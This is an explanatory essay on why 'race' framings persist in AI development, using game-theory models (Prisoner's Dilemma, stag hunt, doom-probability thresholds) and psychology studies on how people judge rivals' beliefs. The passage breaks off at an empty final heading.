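# The Psychology of Arms-Race Thinking: Why "Race" Framings Persist and How They Distort Beliefs about Rivals

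## What it means to call a rivalry a race

An arms race is a contest in which two rivals build up weapons in response to each other, each afraid of what the other would do with a lead. According to CEPA, a think tank in Washington, the idea became prominent in the late nineteenth century, when Britain and its European rivals began competing intensely for naval supremacy. People have since applied it to nuclear missiles, spaceflight and artificial intelligence (AI), often to press for more spending or to attack whoever is in office. Arms-race thinking is the habit of assuming that the rival is hurrying and will not stop, so the only sensible course is to hurry too. Sometimes that is correct. In other cases both sides would do better to slow down, but they hurry because each has misjudged the other or what it would gain by winning.

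In *Let’s think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research organisation AI Impacts suggested a psychological reason why such mistakes last. Her essay argued that people worried about dangerous AI had been too quick to dismiss slowing it down. She wrote that the thought that something is a race “seems much stickier than alternatives”, even where the true incentives do not make it one. She also wrote that people expect an enemy to try to believe falsehoods that will help it race, and that this expectation “feels like realism”. For instance, a government that knew a machine would probably kill its builder would have no reason to build it first, so anyone who expects that government to race must also expect it to underestimate the danger.

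Grace “more weakly” suspected this, and she cited no survey, experiment or history to support it. Her closest evidence is her impression that countries with quite different cultures have converged on similar caution about many risky or ethically troubling technologies. That is a reason not to picture every technology as a contest between countries, but it isn't evidence about why people do so. She also made the conjecture while arguing for slowing AI down, and a reader who favours racing could suspect her of taking a mental shortcut too.

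### Racing, and having reason to race

People who call a rivalry a race may mean that two or more parties are hurrying to build something first, which is a race in behaviour, or that hurrying is the best selfish choice for each party given the true payoffs, which is a race in incentives. An observer can often identify a race in behaviour by watching, but identifying a race in incentives requires knowing what each outcome is really worth to each side, and the fact that they are hurrying doesn't settle that.

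Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, conceded that it sounds strange to deny that AI is a race when the people building it say they are racing. She compared the situation to a room full of champions playing aggressive chess. Anyone watching would call it a chess tournament. But if all the prizes go to the winners at checkers, it is not a chess tournament in the sense that matters, and the champions are following a badly mistaken strategy.

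Chess players know the rules before they play, but AI developers are less sure what they will win. Grace's second image, from the same essay of April 2026, allows for this uncertainty. In it, several cities drag wooden horses through their own gates, each determined to get one inside before its enemies do. A horse may hold treasure or a party of enemy agents, and nobody outside can tell which. A city has little reason to want the biggest horse just because others are hauling theirs in. But if some horses hold treasure that a city could use to overpower its neighbours, then what the neighbours are doing matters a good deal, and the right choice depends on how likely a horse is to hold agents.

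Charles Glaser drew a similar distinction much earlier in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* (2004), where he asked whether a buildup is the best way for a state to achieve security and protect its other vital interests. If a state's surroundings require more arms, arming is its best policy, even if war follows. If they don't, the buildup and the race it sets off make the state less secure. Glaser called only this second kind of race "dangerous", though the two countries might order exactly the same ships in either case.

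Grace insists on the distinction because people use the race to excuse moving fast even when it does great harm to others, and to excuse giving up on agreement, since they presume the other players will never stop. Both excuses hold only if there is a race in incentives. A race in behaviour may rest on a mistake that someone might be able to correct.

Officials already reason this way. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, quote the US secretary of defense, Pete Hegseth, as saying that moving too slowly is a greater danger than “imperfect alignment”. Alignment is the match between an AI system’s goals and those of people. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), American policymakers routinely invoke a race with China to argue for light regulation at home. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could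 come to tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if lagging behind a rival seemed unacceptable. People who never agreed to that risk would also bear it. In a 2023 article for Time, Grace pictured a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person reckons that he can sprint more carefully than Bob, who might go for it anyway, but if the ice breaks, the people who stood still fall in too.

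Even when incentives create a real race, the race justifies less than people claim. It makes hurrying the best selfish choice, but it doesn't make it permissible to risk other people's lives. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that a nation may have a selfish reason to race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work), but that it morally ought to race only if its victory would be much better for the world.

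In some contests, hurrying makes sense only if the other side hurries, so a rival that hurries by mistake can give everyone else a real reason to hurry. Grace wrote in 2022 that holding still may make little sense against an opponent known to be racing by mistake, though it looks better in theory if one is also talking to that opponent. So a rival's mistake may justify some haste, but it is not a reason to stop seeking an agreement.

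### Four patterns of rivalry

In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, a situation is zero-sum when one side's gain equals the other side's loss. Two friends playing cards for money are in a zero-sum situation, because every pound one wins is a pound the other loses. They have nothing to negotiate about, since no result is better for both. A zero-sum belief is the belief, true or false, that a situation is zero-sum. EBSCO's *Zero Sum Game*, a reference article, uses the term "zero-sum bias" for the false kind.

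In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each side does better by arming, whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual arming. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) illustrates the dilemma with two people and their caps. Bill owns a blue cap but likes red better, and Rose owns a red cap but likes blue better. Both would be happiest with two caps and unhappiest with none. Each must either keep the cap, which corresponds to arming, or give it to the other. Bill is better off keeping his whatever Rose does, and the same is true for Rose, so both keep their caps even though both would prefer to swap.

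A stag hunt is a game in which each side's best choice is to match the other, so mutual restraint and mutual arming are both stable. In the fable behind it, which goes back to Rousseau, two hunters can bring down a stag only by working together, while either can probably catch a hare alone. Each prefers the stag and will hunt it if he is sure of his partner, but will settle for a hare if he expects his partner to leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a rational opponent in this game may be quite happy to see the other player do well, provided that he does well too.

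Doubt spoils the hunt. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) applied the fable to disarmament and listed what a hunter might fear about a companion, who might not understand the situation, might lose his self-control at the sight of a rabbit, or might distrust another member of the party. Voicing the suspicion makes things worse, because the others then have more reason to expect the suspicious hunter to leave. Reassurance can be enough to rescue a stag hunt, because the hunters have only defensive reasons to defect. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, Jervis noted, each side has offensive reasons as well. Reassurance therefore achieves nothing in a single round, because a side that feels perfectly safe still gains by arming.

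Writers disagree about which of these games an arms race is. Grace took it to be a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and thought it "very non-obvious" that the AI situation is one. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), on the race to build superintelligent AI, treats arms races that fit the stag hunt, which it calls "trust dilemmas", as relatively common between states.

Planners can also overlook the possibility of mutual restraint. Jervis reproduced part of a 1903 British army memorandum in which W. G. Nicholson weighed three outcomes of British and Russian railway building near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built a line, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost. If only Russia built one, Russia would gain an offensive advantage. If both built, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money to be no better off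 than before. Nicholson favored building. He never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build, an omission that Jervis thought strongly biased the analysis. By Nicholson's own reasoning, that outcome would have left Britain as secure as if both had built, without the expense. Britain might still have had reason to build if having the only line was worth the price, but Nicholson did not make that comparison.

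States can end up arming against each other without any hostile intent. In a security dilemma, steps a state takes for its own defence look threatening to others, who respond in kind. Ordinary precautions at home mostly lack this effect. Jervis remarked that a person who puts bars on the windows need alarm nobody except criminals. But if a nervous householder buys a guard dog big enough to clear the fence, neighbours who have no designs on the house buy dogs too, and the whole street becomes less safe. A navy can cause similar alarm. Britain needed ships to keep its sea lanes open, but they could also raid another country's coast or cut off its colonies. Between the world wars, Ramsay MacDonald told the Japanese that nobody wanted Japan to be insecure. Jervis did not question British desires, but saw the problem in the consequences of British policy.

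In *Psychology and Security*, Jervis looked back on his career and said that analysis of most foreign policy disputes should start by asking whether the hostility reflects a real conflict of interests or is at least partly a self-fulfilling prophecy. He acknowledged that some opponents, such as Hitler, are set on using force whatever anyone offers them. But he thought this claim about an opponent deserved suspicion whenever it appeared, because leaders have so often used it to justify a belligerent policy.

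### Races without a finish line

An arms race has no point at which the competitors stop and one of them has won, though the word “race” also suggests such a finish line. The political scientist Samuel Huntington (1958), in *Arms Races*, defined an arms race as a progressive, competitive increase in armaments by two states or coalitions in peacetime, arising from conflicting purposes or mutual fears. On his account, each side must set its level of arms by the other’s. He did not count the growth of the US Navy in the 1880s and 1890s, because it was apparently unrelated to what any other power was doing.

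When both sides keep adjusting their targets to each other, neither target is fixed. Huntington thought this process could end in war, in an agreement to stop, or with one state holding the advantage it wanted until its rival gave up. When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted his essay in 1987, the editors added a table of the outcomes of his thirteen races. Five had ended in a world war, three had ended in arms control agreements, and four had petered out. The thirteenth, between the United States and the Soviet Union, was still under way.

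Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that the space race had an end point, planting a flag on the Moon, but they deny that AI has one. They argue that competitors copy new techniques quickly, so a lead brings only small and temporary rewards and the contest continues. The US government takes the opposite view in its 2025 action plan for AI, which treats the technology as a contest with a single finish line and a single victor, according to *The Myth of the AI Race* in *Foreign Affairs*.

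Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that a race needs a clearly defined goal (“there is no GDP race”, they remark), but they say that a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so great that whoever holds it can dominate everyone else, could serve as one. They doubt that AI would provide it as readily as advocates of racing suppose. The dispute affects how bad it would be to come second. The loser may never recover if such an advantage is attainable, but can otherwise catch up, which makes a few months’ lead much less important than the image of a finish line would suggest.

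Testing Grace's suspicion therefore means asking three questions about a rivalry. The first is whether the incentives make it a race, since parties can race without such incentives. The second is whether the rival believes what people say it believes. The third, if the answer to either is no, is why the race framing persists.

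## When the incentives make a race and when they do not

In her 2022 essay, Grace compared three small games to show how much the incentive to race changes when a technology might kill its builder. In each game, two players choose at the same time whether to build. She made up the numbers to illustrate the reasoning, so they are not estimates about AI.

### Three games

In the arms race, building weapons costs one unit. A player who ends up with more weapons than the other takes everything the other has, which is worth ten units. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

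| Arms race | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
| **A builds** | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |

If B refrains, A gets 9 by building and 0 by refraining. If B builds, A loses 1 by building and 10 by refraining. Building is better for A either way, and B faces the same payoffs. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, both therefore build and lose 1 each, though each would have got 0 if both had refrained.

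Grace called her second game the suicide race. Building still costs one unit, but if anyone builds, both players lose everything.

| Suicide race | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 0, 0 | −10, −11 |
| **A builds** | −11, −10 | −11, −11 |

Here a player who knows that the rival is building is still one unit better off holding back, so the rival's speed is no reason to hurry. Grace compared this kind of restraint to the way people all over the world eat almost no sand. No treaty is needed, because people only have to know that eating sand is bad for them.

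Few people are certain that powerful AI would kill everyone, so Grace's third game sets the probability of doom (the chance that building the technology destroys everyone, including its builder) at 50%. Each payoff is halfway between its values in the first two games. A lone builder, for example, gets −1, the average of 9 and −11.

| Doom at 50% | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
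| **A builds** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

Each player now does best by copying the other. If B restrains, A gets 0 by restraining and −1 by building, and if B builds, A gets −6 by building and −10 by restraining. The game has become a stag hunt, in which mutual restraint is stable once both sides expect it.

### Where the dilemma ends

Replacing 50% with a variable p shows at what probability one game becomes the next. A lone builder gets 9 with probability 1 − p and −11 with probability p, so the expected payoff is 9 − 20p.

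| Doom with probability p | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 0, 0 | −10, 9 − 20p |
| **A builds** | 9 − 20p, −10 | −1 − 10p, −1 − 10p |

If the rival restrains, building is better than restraint only when 9 − 20p is greater than 0, that is, when p is below 0.45. If the rival builds, a player who restrains loses 10 whatever p is, because the player ends up either conquered or destroyed. A player who builds loses 1 + 10p, which is less than 10 as long as p is below 0.9. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma when p is below 0.45 and a stag hunt when p is between 0.45 and 0.9. Above 0.9, restraint is best whatever the rival does.

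A threshold of 45% would be little comfort to anyone hoping for an agreement, since few people think doom that likely. But it is high because Grace's numbers make extinction no worse than defeat. Either one costs a player ten units. A 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, lets the two differ. If nobody builds, both sides get 0. A side that builds alone gets W, the value of winning, if it keeps control of its AI, and D, a negative number, if it doesn't. On average it gets (1 − p)W + pD, which is more than 0 only when p is below

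W / (W + |D|),

where |D| is the size of the loss. Grace's game fits the same formula. Winning is worth 9 after the cost of building and doom costs 11, so the threshold is 9/20, or 45%.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* was partly a reply to Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety arguments, who had written that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". By the formula, the threshold is 50% only if doom is as bad as winning is good. It falls to 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1% if doom is 99 times as bad. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of 10% or more. They would be at or past the threshold if they thought doom was at least nine times as bad as winning is good. The post describes this assumption as conservative but does not show that either man believes it.

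Ash also feared what would happen to the side that lost. That fear is reasonable, but it doesn't change the threshold, which depends on whether a side would rather build alone or have nobody build. That side doesn't lose to a rival in either case, so the harm from losing doesn't affect the comparison. It matters only if the rival builds, and then it makes restraint more dangerous. Suppose winning is worth 1, doom is worth −9 and the probability of doom is 20%. If losing is worth −1, a side should hold back as long as it thinks the chance of the rival building is below about 56%. If losing is worth −3, the game is still a stag hunt, but the limit falls to about 38%.

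### When restraint still leaves a winner

The threshold does not depend on the fear of losing only if restraint means that nobody builds, and many proposals are less strict. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one. Exactly one of them develops AGI, whatever they choose. That country gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the extra risk they share.

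If both countries go at the normal pace, each has an even chance of being first. Let x be the chance that a cautious country still comes first against an accelerating rival. Accelerating alone then raises a country's chance from 0.5 to 1 − x, a gain worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is more than c, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If it is less, the game is a coordination game with two stable outcomes, like the stag hunt. The report's title describes only the first of these results.

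For instance, if coming first is worth 100 more than coming second and x is 0.2, accelerating gains 30, so the shared cost must be above 30 for restraint to be stable. If the gap is 200, the shared cost must be above 60. A worse defeat does raise the threshold here. Unlike an agreement to stop building, an agreement to build carefully leaves the danger of coming second in place.

Careful work has an advantage of its own, however, if it also makes the rival's system safer. Grace put this into a spreadsheet in which each player divides its effort between safety and speed. She chose a case that sounds like a reason to race:

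- Without safety work there is a 7% chance of doom, and another 7% chance that the world gets stuck with something mediocre.
- The rival puts everything into speed.
- The rival is somewhat more likely to waste a victory, with a 5% chance of spoiling even a safe one.
- Putting all one's own effort into safety cuts one's chance of coming first from 50% to nothing.
- Half of one's safety work carries over to the rival.

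The best choice in Grace's model was still to put everything into safety. By rough arithmetic, if both sides race, there is about a 14% chance of losing nearly all the value of the future, whoever wins. Getting the rival halfway to full safety reduces this to about 7%. Giving up the even chance of winning loses much less, because the rival would spoil only about one safe victory in twenty. In the earlier table, a 7% probability of doom is well within the range that produces a Prisoner's Dilemma, but that table doesn't include safety work. Grace said that her models "probably aren't very good", and the result would change if the rival ignored the safety research or would do something terrible with a victory.

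### The trust dilemma

*The Manhattan Trap* starts from the assumptions of people who want to race and concludes that states face a stag hunt. These people assume that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability at nearly everything, would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. Under those assumptions, the paper argues, a race has three dangers. Rivals might attack the project before it was finished. The builders might lose control of a system able to defeat any army. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's democracy. Both states would therefore rather nobody built superintelligence, and each would build it only if it expected the other to.

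One example in the paper shows how a state might still choose to build. The United States estimates a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It considers Chinese domination as bad as a loss of control. If it cares only about survival, it will build, because 10% is less than 20%. An agreement that brought the chance of a Chinese project below 10% would reverse the choice. But a state that also valued domination for its own sake might build even if it were certain that China would not.

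### If the rival builds anyway

In Grace's image of the Trojan horses, each city risks bringing disaster on itself. But the agents inside a neighbour's horse might go on to sack every other city, and then keeping one's own gates shut would be no protection. Tan (2025) formalised this objection in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In his model, whoever deploys AGI first takes the prize if the AGI is safe. If it isn't, the same disaster hits both players. The expected loss from disaster is therefore the same whether a player goes first or second, so it cancels out when the player compares the two.

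Suppose that building costs 1, that the system has an even chance of being safe, and that the second player gets none of the prize. Going first is better than going second when the prize is worth more than 2. But if a disaster would mean a loss of 10, deploying loses on average unless the prize is worth more than 12. Tan calls the range from 2 to 12 the "suicide region", where rational players deploy at an expected loss because they would lose more by letting the other go first. If a disaster would mean a loss of 100, the region runs from 2 to 102. Making the disaster worse deters neither player and greatly widens the range of prizes for which they deploy at an expected loss.

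In Grace's game, too, making extinction a hundred times worse does not change A's best choice once B is building. Tan is right that the size of a shared catastrophe cannot restrain a player who is sure the rival will go ahead, but his model assumes that certainty. He describes it as a race already under way in which the opponent accelerates by default, unlike the RAND model, in which the countries choose before the race begins. The size of the disaster matters when the rival would also hold back. His result is therefore an argument against stopping alone, and it does not settle whether both could agree to stop.

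It also assumes that a second racer adds no danger. In her TIME article, Grace wrote that the game could change depending on how much the danger rises when more parties speed up. If A's haste makes B cut its safety testing, the expected loss from disaster no longer cancels out, because A can reduce it by slowing down.

Tan found that players who think they are the safer builders have a further incentive to go first, because they expect doing so to reduce the danger. This adds value equal to the harm from a disaster multiplied by the difference in safety. If the disaster would do 100 units of harm and a player thinks its own system is five percentage points safer, going first is worth an extra 5 units. The people who most fear AI may therefore be the most eager to race. Both players can believe they are the safer builder, though at most one of them is right. One of Tan's remedies is to share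 the prize. As the second player's share approaches half, no prize is large enough to justify going first.

### How much winning is worth

If winning is valuable enough, the race is still a Prisoner's Dilemma even when doom is very likely. A reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* pointed out that a winner might use the resources of much of the universe for its own ends, and that a leader who would otherwise die of old age might live more or less forever. If winning were nine times as good as doom is bad, the threshold probability of doom would be 90%. The author replied that most government decision-makers don't consider life extension, though the heads of AI companies very well might. That is a guess about their motives, and under the formula, people who would bet everyone's life on a large enough prize still have reason to race.

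However, the gain from building should be measured against mutual restraint. The post sets the value of restraint at 0, as if nobody would ever build. If a pause only delays AI until it is safe, most of the benefit remains. Suppose winning is worth 90 and doom is worth −10. With restraint at 0, building alone is worthwhile when the probability of doom is below 90%. If each side expects a later, safer AI to be worth 80, that threshold falls to 10%. A leader who expects to die during the pause would value the later AI less.

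The prize may also be harder to win than advocates of racing suppose. Writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz doubted that the United States could build, soon enough to justify the effort, an AI that would let it dominate the world, even if such an AI is possible. The United States was much stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to impose its will. Modern states have also not established lasting contact with the few people on North Sentinel Island, who use Stone Age tools, although he granted that nobody has much to gain there. Even if he is right, AI might still cause a catastrophe, since destroying a civilisation may be easier than ruling it.

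Raising the value of winning also changes the other numbers. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a system able to defeat every army would also do the most damage if its builders lost control of it. The system would probably have to improve very fast to get so far ahead of its rivals, which would leave its builders less time to learn how to control it.

### Expecting to win easily

A side with a large lead might seem to have little reason to negotiate. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a contest between a front-runner and a laggard. Each state either races or pauses to make its system as safe as possible. Pausing slows a state down but keeps it in the contest. If a state wins by racing, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe. The model expresses the harm of a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win.

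When the winner gets everything and the stronger state usually wins, a state that races alone against an evenly matched rival raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 82%. Under the formulas, the two states then face a Prisoner's Dilemma, or something close to it, if catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. From 1.6 to about 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt. Above 8.9 times, each state does better to pause even if the other races.

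In this model, a comfortable lead makes the leader more careful, and the danger comes from the state behind. A state whose lead lets it win 88% of the time when both take equal care will pause whenever its rival does, however small the harm from a catastrophe, because it expects to win anyway. If the harm exceeds about 1.4 times the value of a safe win, it will pause even against a rival that races. The laggard keeps racing until the harm reaches about 3.6 times that value, because taking less care is its best chance of catching up.

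That result depends on the leader keeping its advantage through a pause. If restraint means that nobody builds, a lead has the opposite effect. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing is worth −1, doom is worth −9 and the probability of doom is 5%. A side with a 90% chance of winning expects to gain about 0.3 from an open race and nothing from mutual restraint, so it would refuse even an unbreakable agreement. A footnote to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* calls this kind of game a "Deadlock". It arises only when doom is unlikely enough, because above the post's 10% threshold even the favourite prefers mutual restraint.

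### Cheating on an agreement

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a treaty on superintelligence would be extremely unstable. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes his argument that governments which took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that a few months' delay could leave them behind for good. Either side could too easily achieve "breakout" by suddenly racing ahead, and each would fear that the other was about to. He asked how the climate treaties had gone, and thought them a much easier problem. Ash added that a rival could build its system in secret, and that the other side would have no way to retaliate by the time the system was switched on.

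Cheating is a hard problem in a Prisoner's Dilemma because only reliable detection can stop it. In a stag hunt, neither side has an incentive to cheat a partner it trusts, but Aschenbrenner also mentioned the fear of breakout, and that fear alone can prevent cooperation. The practical question is how sure each side must be that the other will cooperate.

In Grace's game, when the probability of doom, p, is between the two thresholds, a player should restrain if it thinks the chance of the rival restraining is above 0.9/p − 1. If p is 50%, that chance must be above 80%. If p is 60%, it must be above 50%, and if p is 80%, above about 13%. So just above the lower threshold, a small suspicion that the rival won't restrain is enough to start a race that neither side wants.

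*The Manhattan Trap* is more hopeful and argues that even far from perfect inspection could allow cooperation. Its illustrative payoffs, read in the order its argument requires, give each state 10 for mutual restraint, 1 for mutual racing, 2 for racing alone and 0 for being left behind. With those payoffs, a state should restrain if it thinks the other is more than 11% likely to do the same. This optimism about inspection follows largely from setting mutual restraint at ten times the value of mutual racing, and a smaller gap would require more reliable inspection. The paper also expects a superintelligence project to need huge data centres that other countries could see, though it acknowledges that this may change if developers learn to train such systems on scattered or much smaller sites.

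The timing of AGI also matters. In many repeated games, the threat of future punishment keeps players honest. Abraham and colleagues observed that the arrival of AGI would end the game, so a country that cheated and got there first might never be punished. In one version of their model, each country commits to a pace and collects smaller rewards in every round until AGI arrives. Suppose that cheating would leave a country 10 points better off than restraint if AGI arrived in the current round, and 1 point worse off if it did not. Restraint is then the better choice only while the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is below about 9%. Aschenbrenner was writing about the period around the arrival of superintelligence, when that chance would be high and a treaty would be hardest to keep.

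## The expectation that a rival will believe what helps it race

Whether a stag hunt turns into a race depends partly on how dangerous each side thinks the other believes the technology to be. Grace's remark that people expect an enemy to try to believe falsehoods takes up one sentence of her long 2022 essay. Spelled out, the argument behind it has five steps:

1. If a technology endangers whoever builds it, the rival has a selfish reason to hold back.
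2. Beliefs about the danger answer to evidence, and much of that evidence is open to both sides.
3. People nevertheless assume that the rival will think the danger is small.
4. They assume this because thinking so would make the rival faster.
5. But the fact that a belief would help someone race is no evidence that they hold it.

Anyone who expects a rival to race on these grounds has attributed a false belief to it because that belief would make it race harder. Call this a useful false belief. The rival may still race, but the person predicting it has no good reason to think so. Steps 3 and 4 are claims about how people think, so only evidence about people can settle them.

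### How a wrong guess creates a race

Suppose two sides play Grace's game with a 50% chance of doom. Both put the chance at 50%, but each thinks the other puts it at 10%. If the other side restrained, a player who believed 10% would expect to gain 7 by building and 0 by restraining. If the other side built, that player would expect to lose 2 by building and 10 by restraining. Such a player would build in either case, so each side expects the other to build. By its own 50% estimate, each side then expects to lose 6 by building and 10 by restraining. Both therefore build, for an expected loss of 6 each, although each would have got 0 if both had restrained.

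The mistake is hard to notice, because each side then sees the other building, just as a player who believed 10% would.

Both sides can end up racing even if they are less wrong about each other, and less sure. Since the threshold in Grace's game is 45%, it is enough for each to think that the other puts the chance of doom at 40%. A one-in-four suspicion that the rival sees little danger is also enough, because a player who puts the chance of doom at 50% will hold back only if it is more than 80% sure that the rival will too.

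The same thing can happen at lower estimates. In the model from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, suppose winning is worth 1, losing −1 and doom −9. Both sides put the chance of doom at 20%, but each thinks the other puts it at 5% and will therefore build. Each side then expects a payoff of −1.8 from building and −2.6 from restraining, so both build.

This can happen even when one side knows the other's estimate. If A knows that B puts the chance of doom at 50%, but believes B thinks A is complacent, A will expect B to build out of fear. A then has a reason to build too.

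A race can also start when nobody has misjudged anyone. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two governments that almost certainly both prefer mutual restraint, though each would arm if it expected the other to. Neither knows exactly how inclined the other is to arm, and each has a small chance of being a type that always arms. Suppose 2% of governments are of that type. Some others are nervous enough to arm at a 2% risk that the rival will, which raises the risk to, say, 7%. Governments that would arm at a 7% risk now do so too, and the risk rises further. Under some conditions, the only equilibrium is one in which both governments are certain to arm, however rare the type that always arms. An observer who sees two cautious governments racing therefore can't conclude that either attributed a false belief to the other.

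Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, modeled a similar doubt between two AI companies. Each would stop if the other did, but neither is sure that its rival is rational, and an irrational company never stops. Each also learns only after a delay that the other has stopped. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both companies are rational. With one set of the paper's illustrative numbers, this happens when each company gives its rival less than about a 9% chance of being rational. Those numbers describe an extremely dangerous technology, and avoiding disaster with a less dangerous one would require more trust. A company that could not see the danger might behave like the irrational company in this model.

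### What the rival has reason to do, and what it can know

Step 1 is the safest of the five because it is such a modest claim. A player that sees the danger clearly can still decide to build if the prize is large enough or if it is certain that the other side will go ahead. Someone could therefore accept that the rival sees the danger clearly and still predict that it will race.

Step 2 is partly true of AI. Grace thought it was fairly easy to explain the case for worrying about AI, in other countries as well as her own. She had recently written to about a thousand machine learning researchers in Asia, and the hundred or so who replied seemed much like the researchers she dealt with in the United States. This was only her impression, and people who answer a stranger's email may not be typical of those who advise governments. She also said she knew little about what would work in any particular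 country.

Racing can also make evidence less open. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that a race is likely to promote secrecy, which would hinder public debate about the risks and joint safety research by the United States and China. Two governments that began with much the same information could then come to believe different things.

Step 5 needs little defence as stated. In Grace's image of a crowd on thin ice, Bob would get across sooner if he believed the ice was thick, but nobody would take that as a sign that he believes it. The usefulness of a belief would be some evidence that a rival holds it only if something led the rival to adopt beliefs because they were useful.

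### Whether people make the assumption

If people often assume that rivals hold false beliefs that help them race, some of them should say so when they argue about AI. Several people who predict a race give other reasons. Aschenbrenner's fear of breakout was about governments that did take the danger seriously, and Hunter Ash's fear of a secret project did not depend on the rival underestimating the risk. According to the Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, states will race even if catastrophe is likely, because they regard defeat as worse.

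The heads of AI companies have also explained the race in other ways. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused too. Amodei thought the obstacle was the great difficulty of reaching an enforceable agreement, and he did not say that his competitors failed to see the danger.

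Grace's essay contains examples closer to what she suspected. In a conversation she reconstructed, her friends assume that the other side will build powerful AI, and say that the other side may be more foolish than their own and less likely to use safety research. She also quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who complained that the leaders of some large AI projects "vocally disdain all talk of AGI safety". In both examples, people think a rival sees too little danger, as step 3 requires. But Yudkowsky relied on what those leaders had said, and the friends relied on a low opinion of the other side's judgment. None of them argued that the rival would think the danger small because that belief would help it go faster.

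Grace's later account, in her 2026 essay, does not rely on that argument. She traced the presumption that rivals will never stop to how strong the incentives to win seem. People who reason this way may have misread the incentives, but they needn't think the rival believes anything false.

People might also make the assumption without stating it because, as Grace argued, it feels like realism. Someone would have to ask them to find out. No survey appears to have asked people how dangerous they think a rival believes AI to be, and no experiment appears to have tested why they think so. An experimenter could show everyone the same evidence of danger and vary only whether a low estimate of the danger would speed the rival up. If people guessed that the rival's estimate was lower when a low estimate would help it race, that would directly support step 4.

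The closest laboratory test is a study of wishful thinking. In *So Good It Has to Be True*, Hawthorne-Madell and Goodman (2017) asked 40 people about Josh, a character playing a game in which a marble falls through rows of pegs into one of two bins. A spinning wheel determined whether Josh would win or lose a dollar if the marble landed in a certain bin. People expected Josh to think the marble was more likely to land there if he would win money, and less likely if he would lose money. Another 40 people played the game themselves, and the money had no detectable effect on their own estimates.

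These observers expected a bias that the players did not show. By the same reasoning, they might expect a government that badly wants to win to play down the danger. But believing he would win could only please Josh, since it could not affect the marble. The experiment supports the idea that people expect others to believe what those others want to be true, but it does not test whether people expect a rival to believe what would help it win.

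Grace wrote that people expect the enemy to *try* to believe falsehoods, and there is some evidence that people think others can choose their beliefs. *People judge others to have more voluntary control over beliefs* (Cusimano and Goodwin, 2020) reports seven studies which found that people think others can change their beliefs at will more easily than they themselves can. When people consider their own beliefs, they think of the evidence that constrains them, but they don't seem to imagine the same constraint on others. A person who feels unable to ignore evidence of danger might still suppose that a rival government could. This tendency isn't specific to enemies, however, because the studies also found it when people judged those close to them and those who agreed with them.

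Other research found cynicism in some settings but not in others. *"Naive cynicism" in everyday theories of responsibility assessment* (1999) describes studies of married couples, video game players, debaters and darts players, who were cynical about how others would share out credit and blame. But a review, *Naïveté and Cynicism in Negotiations and Other Competitive Contexts*, concluded that people also often fail to consider others' self-interest, and are worse off for it.

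*On Self-Serving Strategic Beliefs* (Ging-Jehli, Schneider and Weber, 2019) tested whether people are more cynical about others when they have a motive to be. In its game, two players, Ann and Bob, start with equal amounts of money. Ann can take some of Bob's, and Bob can then spend what he has left to take money from her. Ann has a motive to think Bob is greedy, because she can then tell herself that she is taking his money only to protect herself. Yet players in Ann's position and neutral observers made almost the same guesses about what Bob would do, and both were close to what players in Bob's position did.

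In another of their experiments, players who could take more from an opponent thought worse of him than players who could take less. But the players who could take more were no more cynical than neutral observers, and those who could take less were too trusting. These results count against the idea that people readily think the worst of an opponent when it suits them. They are weaker evidence about rival governments, because the players had no history of hostility and were guessing what an opponent would do, rather than what he believed.

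### Better reasons to expect racing

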